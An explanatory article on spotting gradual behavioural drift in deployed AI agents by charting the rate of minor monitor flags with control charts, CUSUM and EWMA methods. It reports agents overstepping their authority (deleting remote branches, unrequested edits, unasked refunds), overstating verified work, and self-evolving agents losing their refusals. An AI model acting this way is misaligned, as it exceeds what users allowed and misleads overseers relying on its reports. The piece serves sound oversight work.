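# Detecting gradual behavioural drift in deployed AI agents from minor policy triggers

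## Agents, monitors and the streams of minor triggers they produce

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to edit files, run commands, answer customers or place orders. Companies that deploy agents usually also run a monitor, a program that checks the agents' actions against a policy and flags any that appear to violate it. Most flags concern minor issues and many are mistaken, so a single flag is rarely worth investigating. But if an agent gradually becomes more careless, the monitor should flag more of its actions, and someone tracking the rate of flags might notice the change before a serious incident reveals it.

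Monitoring rates for signs of change dates back to 1924, when Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, proposed the control chart. It plots a measured quantity over time between limits that mark its normal range, and a point outside the limits prompts people to look for a cause. Statisticians have since developed a larger family of change-point methods, procedures for deciding whether and when the distribution of a data stream changed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes applying these methods to deployed language models to judge whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether one answer is good. For agents, a rise in flags is hard to interpret because worse behaviour is only one of several possible causes.

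### What monitors flag

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied the coding agents that engineers at Meta use. They treat an agent's work as a trajectory, a sequence of steps that each contain the model's reasoning, its action and whatever the computer returns. In one trajectory, a user had asked for a code review with a particular tool, set to its thorough mode. The agent skipped the tool and instead collected and read the changed lines itself. The researchers classify this as an ignored instruction. Another minor failure, which they classify as an unrequested change, occurs when an agent edits files unrelated to the request, which the user may then have to restore.

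A monitor can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Meta's monitors are language models that read trajectories. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of a monitor's flags to be correct, and ran the monitors on a tenth of daily traffic, about 8,000 trajectories. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor that works one action at a time. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a classifier that examines the riskier actions before they run and blocks those the user does not seem to have authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier now runs by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

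A minor policy trigger, or trigger for short, is a low-severity flag that doesn't justify action by itself. Claude Code treats blocks similarly. The agent retries after a single block, and the software escalates to a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Many triggers are also borderline. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions, used a language model to judge whether agents had oversold their work. In one session, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the link into the code and seen the deployment succeed, so the claim was probably true. Under the study's rubric, this is a real overstatement but a tough call, and repeated judgements of it would differ. The same conduct can therefore produce a trigger one day and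 not the next.

### Why a single trigger carries little information

The trigger rate is the number of triggers divided by the number of tasks (or actions) checked in a period. If a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and its monitor flags 0.5% of them, the monitor produces 50 triggers a day. The volume in this example is close to that of Meta's monitored sample, but trigger rates differ widely between monitors.

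Anthropic's measurements give plausible error rates for the example. In 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it caught 83% (its sensitivity). If the same rates apply to tasks, and the agents violate the policy in 0.12% of tasks, or 12 a day, the monitor would catch about 10 of the 12 and wrongly flag about 40 of the other 9,988.

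So four triggers in five are false, and even a true one doesn't show whether the agents behave worse than they did last month. Meta's 80% standard is easier to meet because the misbehaviour is common there, with the monitors flagging about 29% of trajectories. Where violations are rare, even a very good monitor mostly flags harmless work.

The 40 false triggers are much less of a problem for the rate. As long as there are still about 40 a day, a change in the number of true triggers shows up as a change in the total.

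### The trigger-rate identity

For a single type of task, write *v* for the violation rate, *s* for the monitor's sensitivity and *f* for its false-positive rate. Then

trigger rate = *v* × *s* + (1 − *v*) × *f*

The left-hand term counts violations the monitor catches, and the right-hand term counts acceptable work it flags by mistake. An agent's tasks come in several types, so the overall trigger rate is the average of each type's rate, weighted by that type's share of the tasks (the workload mix).

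This is elementary probability, and it predates language models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for language models that grade answers. They trace the correction that follows from it to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 used it to adjust estimates of prevalence for the errors of an imperfect test. Solving for the violation rate gives

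*v* = (trigger rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from this formula too. It is tempting to apply it daily and simply read off how often the agents misbehave. With rare violations the temptation is worth resisting. A false-positive rate of 0.4%, measured on 10,000 actions, has a 95% margin of error that runs from about 0.3% to a little over 0.5%. At 0.5% the formula returns a violation rate of zero, and all 50 daily triggers are false. At 0.3% it returns about 0.24%, twice the figure assumed above. The measurements leave the level of misbehaviour almost undetermined.

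Changes in the violation rate are easier to estimate than its level. If the monitor and the workload stay the same, an unknown but constant false-positive rate cancels out when two periods are compared, and the trigger rate changes by (*s* − *f*) times the change in the violation rate. That multiplier is 0.826 in the example, but it can be far smaller. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic checks on a food-ordering agent with a full human reading of its conversations. In one batch, the checks caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the readers confirmed, or 22%. That is a share of problem types, not of single violations, but if the sensitivity to single violations were also 22%, twelve extra violations a day would produce fewer than three extra triggers.

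In a batch of 100 conversations, the check that could block a release flagged none, while readers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had never connected its quality scores to the release check. A chart of these notes might have shown a change in the agent's behaviour, whereas a chart of failed release checks would have stayed at zero however badly the agent handled its orders. Developers therefore need to decide what counts as a trigger before they begin any statistical analysis.

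The identity also shows how three different events can produce the same rise. For the workload case, suppose routine edits make up 80% of tasks and trigger the monitor 0.3% of the time, while infrastructure work makes up the other 20% and triggers it 1.3% of the time.

| What changes | Expected triggers a day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 true + 40 false = 50 |
| Behaviour: the violation rate doubles, from 0.12% to 0.24% | 20 true + 40 false = 60 |
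| Monitor: the false-positive rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5% | 10 true + 50 false = 60 |
| Workload: infrastructure work grows from 20% to 30% of tasks | 21 from edits + 39 from infrastructure = 60 |

The trigger count rises by a fifth if agents misbehave twice as often, or if the monitor's false-positive rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point. A chart of the total cannot distinguish the two. The table also treats the causes as more separate than they are, because a monitor's sensitivity depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge did best on errors visible in a single reply and worst on errors visible only across the whole conversation. When a company's customers start holding longer conversations, this change in workload lowers the monitor's average sensitivity, even if the monitor itself stays the same.

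### Where behavioural drift comes from

Behavioural drift is a lasting change, whatever its cause, in how an agent acts when given the same kind of task. Changes in the work or in the monitor do not count as drift.

A new model is the obvious cause of drift. When Nanda and colleagues compared two Claude models in the same role at Meta, the newer one (Opus 4.5) ignored instructions in 13.2% of trajectories, compared with 18.7% for the older one (Sonnet 4.5), but got stuck in loops in 3.6%, compared with 2.2%. A pooled trigger rate would have shown only the net effect. The mix of misbehaviour can also change over longer periods. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 coding sessions, reports that the overall rate of misalignment fell while violations of users' constraints made up a growing share of it.

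Customers may not know when an agent has changed. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that behaviour can shift while the model's public name stays the same, because developers also alter prompts, tools and safety measures. Anthropic described such a case in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 4, 2026, it lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it shipped a caching change with a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced code quality. It had undone all three changes by April 20.

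An agent that stores experience and draws on it later can also change without any action by its developer. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent distil strategies from its own past work for three rounds. Its rate of refusing harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, with no change to the underlying model. They also sketch a customer-service agent that learns from its records that refunds go with good ratings and starts offering them unasked. This is close to an ideal case for monitoring a trigger rate, since each refund is minor and only their growing frequency would be alarming. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for such failures, lists 36 types of risk from contaminated memory in seven domains.

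The remaining source is further training, or fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues trained two small models on tasks the models had set themselves, and tested their safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually.

### Steps, ramps and drift within a session

That gradual decline is a ramp, while a changed default setting produces a step, meaning the behaviour moves to a new level at once and stays there. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes a ramp that steepens, in which a stability index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions early on and by 0.19 later. These figures come from a simulation, not from deployed agents.

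The distinction is harder to see in aggregate data. Each of Anthropic's three changes was a step for the users it reached, but the changes reached different users on different dates, and the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It has since promised gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality. This is sensible, but it means that a change reaching another tenth of users each week will appear as a ten-week ramp in the total trigger rate, even though it is a step for each user.

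"Drift" can also refer to a separate phenomenon within one session, where an agent may start a long task within its instructions and stray from them forty actions later. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority during multi-step tasks, and ran each task four times. Each model's rate varied little between runs, and when an agent strayed on a task at least once, it did so in roughly 83–86% of that task's runs. An agent that oversteps at the same point in the same long tasks every week is a problem, but its trigger rate is flat, so a chart designed to detect change will not flag it. If users start assigning longer tasks, the rate will rise even though the agent behaves as before.

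### Noise, baselines and two ways to be wrong

The daily count of triggers varies even when the agent's behaviour, the workload and the monitor are all fixed. Chance affects which tasks arrive and which way borderline judgements go. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) also note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, their review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an agent given the same task twice may do different things. If each task has the same small chance of a trigger, independently of the rest, the daily count very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With a mean of 50, the standard deviation is about 7, and the count will lie between 36 and 64 on roughly 19 days in 20. Real counts usually vary more, because one broken tool can cause triggers in dozens of tasks in an afternoon.

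New data are compared against a baseline, which consists of the trigger rate and its normal variation. In the example, the mean estimated from thirty quiet days has a standard error of about 1.3 triggers a day, provided that nothing drifted during that period. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and detecting drift among the unsolved difficulties of monitoring.

Comparing daily counts by eye is unreliable here. The difference between two daily counts has a standard deviation of 10, so two days will differ by ten or more about a third of the time even when nothing has changed. If the violation rate doubles, the mean rises to 60, but a day after the change will still show no more triggers than a day before it in almost one comparison out of five. Picking out the most extreme days is even more misleading. In an ordinary month, the busiest day has about 29 more triggers than the quietest,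 for example 65 against 36, which a manager could mistake for a near doubling.

A fixed rule has error rates that can be calculated. Suppose the company raises an alarm on any day with 72 or more triggers, about three standard deviations above the mean. If nothing has changed, such a day occurs once every 500 days on average. This mean time to a false alarm is called the rule's average run length without change, or ARL0. The detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm. If the mean jumps to 60 triggers a day, each day has about a 7% chance of reaching 72, so the average delay is two weeks. Lowering the limit to 65 cuts the average delay to less than four days but causes a false alarm every six weeks on average.

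Both rules test each day's count separately, which wastes most of the evidence. Ten extra triggers in a day amount to 1.4 standard deviations. If that excess continues for a week, the total is 420 triggers, against 350 expected from the baseline. The weekly total has a standard deviation of 19, so the excess is nearly four standard deviations. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the daily deviations from the baseline. This helps more with ramps than with steps, because a ramp changes the count very little each day. If the same rise from 50 to 60 takes ten weeks, the expected daily count goes up by one trigger a week, or about a seventh of a trigger a day, while the daily count has a standard deviation of about seven.

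## The cumulative sum chart and the trade-off between false alarms and delay

A plain running total of daily deviations from the baseline makes a poor alarm because it can move far from zero by chance. With a mean of 50 triggers a day and no change in behaviour, the total has a standard deviation of about 71 after 100 days. If it stands at −70 when the agents begin to produce ten extra triggers a day, it takes about a week to return to zero. E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the CUSUM, which subtracts an allowance from each day's deviation, so that the sum tends to fall while nothing is wrong, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative.

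If *x* is the day's count and *S* the sum, the rule is

*S* (today) = max(0, *S* (yesterday) + *x* − *k*)

and the chart raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The reference value *k* is the baseline plus the allowance, and it depends on the size of the rise that the chart should detect. The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay.

### Where the reference value comes from

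Suppose the mean count is *r*₀ before the change and *r*₁ after it. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better one rate explains a day's count than the other:

*z* = ln(probability of *x* at rate *r*₁ ÷ probability of *x* at rate *r*₀)

It is positive when the higher rate fits better. For Poisson counts it works out as

*z* = *x* × ln(*r*₁/*r*₀) − (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

and dividing by ln(*r*₁/*r*₀) leaves *x* − *k*, where

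*k* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ ln(*r*₁/*r*₀)

For a rise from 50 to 60 triggers a day, *k* is 10 ÷ 0.1823, or 54.85, so a day with 55 or more triggers is evidence for the rise and a day with fewer is evidence against it.

Nobody knows in advance when the change will begin, so the calculation adds up *z* from each possible starting day to the present and keeps the largest total. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) shows that this maximum follows Page's recursion exactly. The recursion restarts at zero when every past starting day has a total of zero or less. The data then favour no change so far, and the older days can drop out of the calculation.

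The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives the same rule more visually. A running total of *z* that is never reset tends to fall before the change and rise after it, so it makes sense to raise an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point. *S* is the height of that rise. The last day on which *S* was zero also gives an estimate of when the change began, so an investigator can start reading the logs from there.

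### Nine days by hand

The counts below are invented. The mean is 50 for the first four days and 60 from day 5 on. With *k* at 54.85 and *h* at 23, the ARL0 is about a year.

| Day | Triggers | Triggers − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | −7.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | +3.15 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 52 | −2.85 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 49 | −5.85 | 0 |
| 5 | 63 | +8.15 | 8.15 |
| 6 | 56 | +1.15 | 9.30 |
| 7 | 66 | +11.15 | 20.45 |
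| 8 | 53 | −1.85 | 18.60 |
| 9 | 62 | +7.15 | 25.75 (alarm) |

No single day here is alarming. The busiest has 66 triggers, and an unchanged agent produces a day at least that busy about once every two months. Day 8 even looks like a return to normal, but it takes less than two points off the sum. By day 9 the five counts since the last zero are about 109 times more probable at 60 triggers a day than at 50. (Multiplying 25.75 by 0.1823 gives the log-likelihood ratio, 4.69, and *e* to that power is 109.)

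### Charts for single tasks and for the gaps between triggers

The company can update the chart after each task instead of waiting for the end of the day. In this Bernoulli form, each observation is a task that either triggers the monitor or doesn't. To detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, the chart adds 0.1823 to the sum for each trigger and subtracts 0.0010 for each task without one, so one trigger offsets about 181 such tasks. The sum therefore tends to fall at the baseline rate, where a trigger arrives once in 200 tasks on average, and to rise at 0.6%, where one arrives once in 167.

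A related form uses the time between triggers, adding *k* minus the latest gap to the sum. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, gives this *k* as the reciprocal of the reference value for counts. In the example, it is about 26 minutes, which lies between the mean gaps of 29 minutes at the baseline and 24 minutes after the rise. This form can detect larger rises quickly. One of Bourke's designs has an ARL0 of 2,000 events, or 40 days at 50 triggers a day. When the rate jumps by half, that design raises an alarm after about 55 events on average, or some 17 hours at the new rate.

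However, agents probably receive more work at noon than at midnight, so a chart of gaps in minutes would show a deterioration every morning. The Bernoulli form avoids this because it counts tasks instead of minutes. Bourke shows that the same design tables work for it if the baseline proportion is no more than about 0.5%, and the example is right at that limit. A daily chart can also allow for uneven volume if *k* is a fixed share of the day's tasks. That share is 0.5485%, so on a day with 8,000 tasks instead of 10,000, *k* falls to 43.9.

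### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No rule for using the same counts has the shortest average delay for every possible date of the change, so Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, compared rules by their worst case. Among rules whose ARL0 is at least some chosen value, the best by this criterion has the smallest average delay when the change comes on the worst possible date, after the least helpful earlier data. For a CUSUM, the least helpful data are those that leave the sum at zero just before the change.

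As the ARL0 grows, the smallest achievable worst-case delay approaches

delay ≈ ln(ARL0) ÷ *D*

and Page's chart attains it. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average value of *z* on a day after the change. For Poisson counts

*D* = *r*₁ × ln(*r*₁/*r*₀) − (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

which is 0.94 in the example. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of accumulated evidence. Each observation after the change adds *D* nats on average, and the detector must accumulate ln(ARL0) nats before it raises an alarm. The study looks for the point in a text where a language model starts to hallucinate. It estimates that its 33 measurements provide about 3.5 nats per token (roughly a word or part of one), nearly as much evidence as four days of trigger counts.

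The logarithm comes from how rarely chance produces strong evidence of a change. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio for any fixed starting day has an average of exactly 1, so it has at most a 1 in 365 chance of ever reaching 365. Lorden proved that a rule which in effect starts such a test afresh every day has an ARL0 of at least 365 days, so a threshold of ln(365), or 5.9, on the log-likelihood ratio is always high enough. Each further nat multiplies the ARL0 by about *e* but adds only 1/*D* days of delay, because evidence of a real change accumulates at a steady rate. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) states that the ARL0 grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it.

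Lorden's result applies in the limit of very large ARL0. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed that restriction. For any required ARL0, if the CUSUM chart's threshold gives exactly that value, no other rule that meets the requirement has a smaller worst-case delay. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this worst-case delay as the longest average delay over all possible data before the change.

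This theorem is unusually strong, but it assumes that the observations are independent, that both rates are known, and that the change is a single, lasting step. Clustered triggers are not independent, and a ramp is not a single step. The worst case can also be defined in other ways. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe an alternative criterion, due to Moshe Pollak, that averages over the data before the change. They also describe an alternative procedure, Shiryaev–Roberts, that has a shorter average delay than CUSUM when the change comes late.

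The criterion makes little practical difference to the choice of *k*. Bourke measured delay from the moment of a change in a long-running chart and searched for the best *k* in 90 designs. He always found one slightly better than the likelihood-ratio value. The gain reached about 10% for a chart with a false alarm every 25 events, but it was never more than 0.6% at an ARL0 of 2,000 events.

Raising *D* brings much larger gains. For small rises, *D* is roughly the square of the rise divided by twice the baseline, so halving the rise from ten triggers a day to five cuts *D* from 0.94 to 0.24. Doubling the number of monitored tasks doubles *D*, and a more precise monitor also raises it. If the company could halve its 40 false triggers a day without losing any true ones, a doubling of violations would take the daily count from 30 to 40, and *D* would rise to 1.5.

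### Calculating the delay

The ratio of ln(ARL0) to *D* is 6.3 days for an ARL0 of 365, but this is only the leading term of the answer, and here it is more than a day too high. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a closer formula that David Siegmund published in 1985. It treats the counts as normally distributed and measures everything in standard deviations:

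average run length = (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

Δ is the mean daily change in the sum, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166. Adding 1.166 corrects for the sum jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it.

In the example, the standard deviation is 7.07, so ten extra triggers are 1.414 standard deviations. The normal version of *k* is 55, halfway between the means before and after the change. Before the change, Δ is −0.707, and an average run length of 365 days requires a *b* of 4.185. Subtracting 1.166 and converting from standard deviations to triggers gives a threshold of 21.3. After the change, Δ is +0.707, and the same formula gives an average delay of 4.9 days. For a rise of 10%, with *k* at 52.5, the average delay is 14.3 days.

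Poisson counts are slightly skewed towards high values, which makes false alarms more frequent than the normal formula suggests. A threshold of 21.3 would produce one roughly every 250 days. Repeating the calculation with the Poisson likelihood ratio gives a threshold near 23, the value in the hand-worked table, and delays of 5.1 and 14.6 days. A company can compute exact figures with a free function documented in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts*. The function treats the sum as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its present one.

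The natural comparison is a chart that tests each day's count alone. No whole-number limit gives it an ARL0 of exactly 365 days: a limit of 71 triggers gives 336 and a limit of 72 gives 497. Interpolating between them, the average delay is about 12 days for a 20% rise and 50 for a 10% rise. (A normal approximation gives 9 and 41 days, but only because it puts the limit at 69.6, and counts of 70 or more occur every 231 days without any change.)

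| ARL0 (days) | 20% rise: CUSUM | 20% rise: single days | 10% rise: CUSUM | 10% rise: single days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 18 |
| 365 | 4.9 | 12 | 14 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 21 | 18 | 109 |
| 3,650 | 7.2 | 47 | 23 | 306 |

These are average delays in days, with each CUSUM tuned to the rise in its column. The Poisson correction would add at most half a day. A company that accepts a false alarm every month gains little from the CUSUM. For a 20% rise, reducing false alarms from one a year to one a decade adds 2.3 days to the CUSUM's delay and 35 days to the single-day chart's.

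If 12 extra violations a day cause the 20% rise, about 60 of them would occur before the CUSUM raised an alarm, and about 140 before the single-day chart did.

### When the real rise is smaller than the chart expects

A chart tuned to a 20% rise implicitly assumes that the count will go to 60 or stay at 50. If violations increase by a quarter instead of doubling, the count rises by only 5%, to 52.5. That is still below *k*, so the sum keeps tending back to zero even though the agents' behaviour has worsened, and it takes an unlucky run of days to raise an alarm. Siegmund's formula covers these cases too. (When the mean equals *k*, it reduces to *b*².)

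| Real rise | CUSUM tuned to 10% | CUSUM tuned to 20% | Single days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | 61 | 125 |
| 10% | 14 | 18 | 50 |
| 20% | 5.7 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

All three charts have an ARL0 of 365 days, and the entries are average delays in days. For a rise of 1%, the chart tuned to 20% would take about eight months to raise an alarm. Even if nothing had changed, it would raise a false alarm after a year on average, so an alarm at eight months is almost no evidence that the agents have changed.

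Raising the threshold lengthens the delay much more for small changes than for large ones. With an ARL0 of ten years, the same chart finds a 20% rise in 7 days instead of 5, but a 5% rise takes about seven months instead of two. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) prove the general pattern in *Many Steps into One*. If the sum drifts upwards after the change, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL0. If the sum has no drift, the delay grows with the square of the logarithm, and if it still drifts downwards, the delay grows with a power of the ARL0.

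Zhou and colleagues study the stored answers that language-model agents reuse, which go stale when the underlying facts change. Many such systems keep a score that goes up by one for each success and down by one for each failure. Zhou and colleagues show that such a score, if it has a ceiling, is a CUSUM whose designers never chose what it should detect. For an answer that normally fails 5% of the time, equal weights amount to a test for a failure rate of 95%. When the real rate rises to 25%, the score keeps recovering after failures. At an ARL0 of about 160,000 uses, weighting a failure seven times as heavily as a success cut the detection delay from about 230 uses to 41. At an ARL0 of three million, detection took 54 uses with the weighted score and about 700 with the unweighted one.

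A score without a ceiling is worse still, because an answer with a long record of success has to fail enough times to offset that record before anyone notices that it has gone stale. The plain running total of triggers has the same defect, and any dashboard that reports a cumulative violation rate since launch could have it too.

The table also suggests tuning the chart to the smallest rise that would justify action. Tuning the CUSUM to 10% delays detection of a 20% rise by less than a day, but detects a 5% rise almost three weeks sooner. Zhou and colleagues support this advice with a proof that, when only a range of possible failure rates is known, tuning to its lower end gives the best worst-case performance, to a first approximation. The choice of chart hardly matters for large jumps. All three charts take about two days to detect a 40% rise, and Bourazas, in lecture notes from the University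 of the Aegean, calls Shewhart charts perfectly fine for large jumps.

### Choosing how often to be wrong

With an ARL0 of 365 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63% within a year and about 8% within any given month, because false alarms arrive at nearly random times.

The ARL0 also depends on how accurate the baseline is. If the chart assumes a mean of 50 but the true mean is 51.3, false alarms will come about every 130 days instead of every 365. If the true mean is 48.7, they will come about every three years, and real changes will take longer to detect. Either error is only one standard error for a thirty-day baseline, too small to notice on a graph. Irregular timing can also make false alarms more frequent. When Bourke made the gaps between events moderately more variable than the design assumed, an ARL0 of 300 events fell to 98.

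The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each one costs. Xie lists recalibration, an audit, human review and suspending a feature among the possible responses to an alarm on a language model, and their costs differ greatly. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use Lorenzen and Vance's 1986 cost model from manufacturing, which adds up the costs of sampling, searching for a cause when there is none, finding and repairing a real one, and running the process badly in the meantime.

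For triggers, a stripped-down version is enough. Monitoring already happens, and real changes need repair whichever chart finds them, so only false alarms and delay depend on the threshold. The yearly cost is then

(false alarms a year × cost of an investigation) + (real changes a year × delay × cost of a day's delay)

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL0, the cheapest choice has a simple form:

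ARL0 ≈ *D* × (cost of an investigation ÷ cost of a day's delay) × (days between real changes)

Suppose a company counts one investigation as equal to four days of undetected drift, and the agents' violation rate doubles twice a year. The best ARL0 is then about 700 days. The yearly loss at that setting, measured in days of undetected drift, is about 13. It rises only to about 14 at an ARL0 of one year and 15 at ten years, but to 22 at 100 days and 54 at 30 days. Any real company would have to guess the inputs, so it is safer to err towards a long ARL0, because a value several times too long adds much less to the loss than one several times too short.

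A longer ARL0 also increases the share of alarms that are real. With two real changes a year, about two in three alarms are real at an ARL0 of 365 days, but only one in seven at 30 days. Engineers who have investigated six false alarms may investigate the next alarm less carefully. The cost model omits this effect because it assumes that every investigation of a real change succeeds.

After a repair, the sum restarts at zero or, if the company isn't sure the repair worked, halfway to the threshold. This head start shortens the delay if the problem persists, but it also makes false alarms more likely. In an example from a 1985 paper by James Lucas, which Knoth uses as a check, the head start reduces the ARL0 from 438 to 333.

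### Many charts at once

The chart described so far detects only increases in triggers. A decrease can also matter, for instance if the monitor has stopped catching a type of violation, and a mirror-image sum will detect it. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay state that when both sums are run, their false-alarm rates add. Two one-sided charts with an ARL0 of 365 days each will together produce a false alarm about every 183 days.

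False alarms add up quickly in a large deployment. A company with 20 agents and ten types of trigger might keep a chart for each combination, or 200 in all. If each chart has an ARL0 of 365 days, together they produce 200 false alarms a year on average, or one every 1.8 days. That average holds whether or not the charts are independent, but if they share a monitor or a source of tasks, the false alarms arrive in bunches.

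Delay grows roughly with the logarithm of ARL0, so a stricter threshold increases the delay by much less than it increases ARL0. To get one false alarm a month from all 200 charts together, each needs an ARL0 of 6,000 days. For a chart that receives 50 triggers a day, this increases the average delay in detecting a 20% rise from 4.9 days to 7.7, and a 10% rise from 14 days to 25. A set of single-day charts would need about two months to detect the 20% rise.

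Those delays apply when every chart receives 50 triggers a day. If the company instead divides its 50 among 200 charts, each gets one every four days, and *D* falls to a two-hundredth of its former value. Each chart then needs 200 days to collect as much evidence as the pooled chart collects in one. Splitting helps when a change is large and confined to one part of the deployment. If one agent among twenty starts to produce three times as many triggers, the pooled count rises by only 10%, from 50 to 55 a day, while that agent's own count rises from 2.5 to 7.5. *D* is 0.24 for the pooled chart and 3.2 for the agent's own. If all twenty agents become slightly more careless at once, the pooled chart will detect the change first. A company can run both kinds, but it will then also get the false alarms from one more chart.

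## Moving averages and other change-point methods

A CUSUM chart requires a known baseline, a chosen size of rise and a formula for how counts vary by chance. Some other methods need less information but usually take longer to detect a rise. The comparisons below use the running example of 50 triggers a day and, unless stated otherwise, an ARL0 of 365 days.

### Shewhart charts

The single-day rule in the earlier tables is a Shewhart chart. For Poisson counts its upper limit is

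baseline + *L* × √baseline

where *L* is the only setting. An *L* of 3 gives the limit of 72 triggers used earlier.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, cite a proof by Lucas that the Shewhart chart is optimal for large jumps. Their tables show that it detects a jump of four standard deviations (from 50 triggers a day to 78) after 1.2 observations on average, slightly sooner than a typical moving average does.

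They also point out that a Shewhart chart can detect smaller changes if each point contains more data. If the company plots weekly totals and raises an alarm at about 389 triggers, it still gets one false alarm a year. The average delay is then about 7.5 days for a 20% rise and 17 days for a 10% rise, compared with 12 and 50 days for the daily chart. The weekly chart performs well for such a simple method, but it assumes that chance variation averages out over the week. If tasks are harder in some weeks than in others, a bigger sample doesn't remove that variation, and the chart will raise more false alarms than planned.

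### Exponentially weighted moving averages

S. W. Roberts described the EWMA chart in 1959. It updates a running average, *z*, by mixing in each new count:

*z* (today) = *a* × *x* + (1 − *a*) × *z* (yesterday)

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1, and *z* usually starts at the baseline. If *a* is 0.25, today's count makes up 25% of the average, yesterday's 19%, and the count from a week ago 3%. If *a* is 1, the chart is a Shewhart chart.

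Averaging makes *z* less variable than the counts. When the counts are independent, its variance after *t* days is

variance of *x* × *a* ÷ (2 − *a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)^(2*t*))

The last factor soon approaches 1, so most charts ignore it. For Poisson counts the upper limit is then

baseline + *L* × √(baseline × *a* ÷ (2 − *a*))

With *a* at 0.25, the standard deviation of *z* is 2.67 triggers. An *L* of about 2.7 gives an ARL0 of a year and a limit of 57.3 triggers.

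On the nine invented counts from the CUSUM example, *z* is 50.9 on day 4, just before the rate rises. It reaches 54.0 on day 5 and 57.35 on day 7, narrowly crossing the limit two days before the CUSUM did. By day 8 it has fallen back to 56.3. The early alarm was luck, because on average the two charts are almost equally fast:

| Chart | 10% rise | 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, single days | 50 | 12 |
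| EWMA, *a* = 0.25 | 17 | 5.0 |
| EWMA, *a* = 0.1 | 13 | 5.5 |
| CUSUM tuned to 20% | 18 | 4.9 |
| CUSUM tuned to 10% | 14 | 5.7 |

The entries are average delays in days. The EWMA rows are estimates based on Lucas and Saccucci's tables, which assume normally distributed data. The comparison slightly favours the EWMA because it starts at its usual value, while the CUSUM starts at zero, its least favourable value.

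The weight *a*, like the CUSUM's reference value, is chosen to suit the size of change to be detected. Smaller changes need a smaller weight, which averages over more days. Lucas and Saccucci found that weights between 0.25 and 0.5, which textbooks of the time often suggested, are best for changes of about two standard deviations. For a change of one standard deviation (seven triggers a day in the example), the best weight is between about 0.1 and 0.15 when the ARL0 is 500 or more. They concluded that EWMA and CUSUM charts differ so little in detection speed that a company already using one should keep it.

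Unlike a CUSUM, which resets at zero, an EWMA has inertia because it can fall well below its usual value during a run of quiet days. With *a* at 0.1, the limit is 53.9, and *z* will sometimes be as low as 46.8 when the agents' behaviour changes. If the mean then jumps to 60, the expected path of *z* takes about seven days to reach the limit, compared with five from the baseline. Lucas and Saccucci calculated the worst case for a two-sided chart with a weight of 0.133, in which *z* is near one limit when the process shifts towards the other. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the average delay rises from 5.6 observations to 8.4.

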